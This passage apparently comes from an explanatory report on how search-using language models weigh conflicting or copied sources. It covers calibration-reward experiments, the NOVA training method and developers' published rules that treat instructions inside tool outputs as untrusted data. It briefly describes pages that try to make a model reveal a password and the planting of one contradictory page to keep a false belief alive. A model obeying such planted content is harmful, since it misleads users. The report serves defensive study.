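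Xuan and colleagues trained three Qwen models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. During training, the models could search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The table shows results for the smallest model. The training did not include SimpleQA Verified, the second question set.

| Reward in training | Natural Questions: accuracy | ECE | SimpleQA Verified: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
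| Correct answers only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 34.8% | 0.610 |
| Plain Brier (λ = 1) | 22.3% | 0.091 | 21.2% | 0.027 |
| Brier with λ = 1/3 | 44.5% | 0.307 | 35.8% | 0.203 |
| Margin-separated | 45.5% | 0.303 | 36.6% | 0.192 |

With the plain Brier reward, this model had the best calibration but lost almost half its accuracy on Natural Questions, as one would expect if it had learned to give wrong answers with low confidence. Accuracy fell with this reward in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. With the margin-separated reward, accuracy rose in six and fell by less than a point in the other three. The largest relative reduction in ECE was 68%, from 0.610 to 0.192.

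Much of the benefit seems to come from having some margin, whatever the exact formula. With λ = 1/3, a right answer at zero confidence gets a reward of 2/3 and a wrong one gets 0. The smallest model did nearly as well with this setting as with the new formula. The larger models gained more from the new formula, especially in accuracy.

The improvement carried over to two other settings. When the models trained on the Wikipedia copy searched the live web instead, they were better calibrated than models trained only for correct answers, and their accuracy differed by less than a point. A separate model trained with the same reward to solve mathematics problems using a code interpreter also became better calibrated, but its errors in confidence remained large, particularly on the hardest problems.

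Even the successful models were overconfident on ordinary search questions. Liu and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that an ECE above 0.25 is unsatisfactory, and with the margin-separated reward, five of the six results on Natural Questions and HotpotQA exceeded that. The tests also contained no planted falsehoods or sets of copied pages. This kind of reward teaches a model how often it is wrong on the kind of evidence used in training, so it may do little against a campaign of agreeing pages if the training included nothing similar.

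### Training on conflicting passages

NOVA, the method that Liu and colleagues developed after their calibration tests, includes contradictions in its training. The method has three rules. If the passages contradict one another, the model should fall back on its parametric knowledge, or what it already knows. If some are irrelevant, it should ignore them. If none helps, it should again answer from its parametric knowledge.

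To create training examples, Liu and colleagues gave a model questions from HotpotQA, each with three passages. Some sets contained the correct passage and at least one that contradicted it, others contained the correct passage and unhelpful text, and the rest had no useful passage. Several times per question, the model judged each passage and the set as a whole, then gave an answer and its confidence. The researchers discarded responses that misjudged a passage or did not apply the rules. For each question, they kept the remaining response whose confidence best matched the outcome. They then trained the same model on the resulting 2,000 or so examples.

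The table compares NOVA with a prompt that stated the rules and with training on the same answers and confidence figures without the reasoning. It gives the expected calibration error (ECE) averaged over four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Method | Three prepared passages | Five prepared passages | Real search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Rules in the prompt | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
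| Training without the reasoning | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| NOVA | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Liu and colleagues report improvements over the ordinary prompt of 10.9% with three passages and 8.0% with five, measured as differences in ECE points. On the three-passage test, putting the rules in the prompt alone produced about half of the gain. Training on the confidence figures alone produced no improvement on that test, so the written judgments about the passages apparently mattered. Average accuracy held steady or improved in three of the four models.

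The results with real search pages are encouraging because the training passages were synthetic. But Liu and colleagues note that the first rule may improve calibration only by lowering confidence when sources disagree, without correcting a wrong answer. The lower confidence would still be a useful warning to users.

### Developers' written rules

AI companies also publish documents describing how their models should behave, including how the models should treat what they read. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* calls search results, documents and tool outputs "conversational inputs" and asks Claude to use good judgment about them. Claude may reasonably trust an established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should show "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites". Claude should treat any instructions in such material as information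 rather than commands.

In Yang and colleagues' code tests, this standard would require a model to act on a conflict between the tool's output and its own calculation, which the Qwen3 models often failed to do. The passage on conversational inputs doesn't mention copied or repeated sources, so a model would have to work out how to treat them from the general call for judgment. This fits the document's stated preference for judgment over fixed rules. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution*, the January 2026 announcement of the document, calls it a crucial part of training but warns that Claude's outputs may not always follow it.

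OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) lists several ways for a model to reduce the harm from its mistakes, including trying to avoid factual errors, expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. An agent that notices a contradiction and doesn't report it falls short of the last two.

The Model Spec's best-known mechanism, the "chain of command", deals with conflicting instructions, not with which claims to believe. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that it decides which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. The first version of the spec, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, described tool outputs and attached files as "untrusted data", which meant that a model should not obey instructions inside them. This rule covers a page that tells a model to reveal a password, but not one that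 calmly gives the wrong baking temperature, because that page contains no command to refuse.

Companies leave part of the checking to users. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses* advises them to read the sources Claude cites, because the quality of an answer depends on those sources. Reading them would expose a claim that the cited page doesn't support, but users would have to trace each page back to discover that five cited pages all came from one press release.

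### When a model discounts agreement too much

Every remedy that makes a model harder to mislead can also make it harder to correct. Suppose a model is 95% sure that a country's former chancellor is still in office, and five independent reports name a successor. If each report is as informative as a review in the supplement example, the five should raise the probability of the successor from 5% to 98%. A model that treated them as copies of one report would raise it only to 17% and keep giving the old name.

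True corrections often spread by copying, as when hundreds of sites reprint an official announcement. A model can safely ignore the reprints only if it gives the announcement itself enough weight. A model trained to disregard repetition without learning which sources to trust would reject true corrections along with rumors. So it matters that Schuster and colleagues measured how much of the original source preference survived.

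For questions about current facts, too much doubt could easily do more harm than too little. Yang and colleagues measured 94.2% accuracy with search and about 53% without it. At those rates, even an agent that believed every false result would be more accurate if it trusted search than if it ignored it, unless more than about 44% of searches returned false answers. The balance is different for an obscure topic on which one publisher controls most of the pages, so a single level of skepticism can't be right for both kinds of question.

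NOVA's first rule is especially risky because it makes the model return to its parametric knowledge whenever passages conflict, however many independent sources are on one side. If the model followed the rule strictly, someone could keep an outdated or false belief alive in it by getting a single contradictory page into the search results, because the model would then disregard them all.
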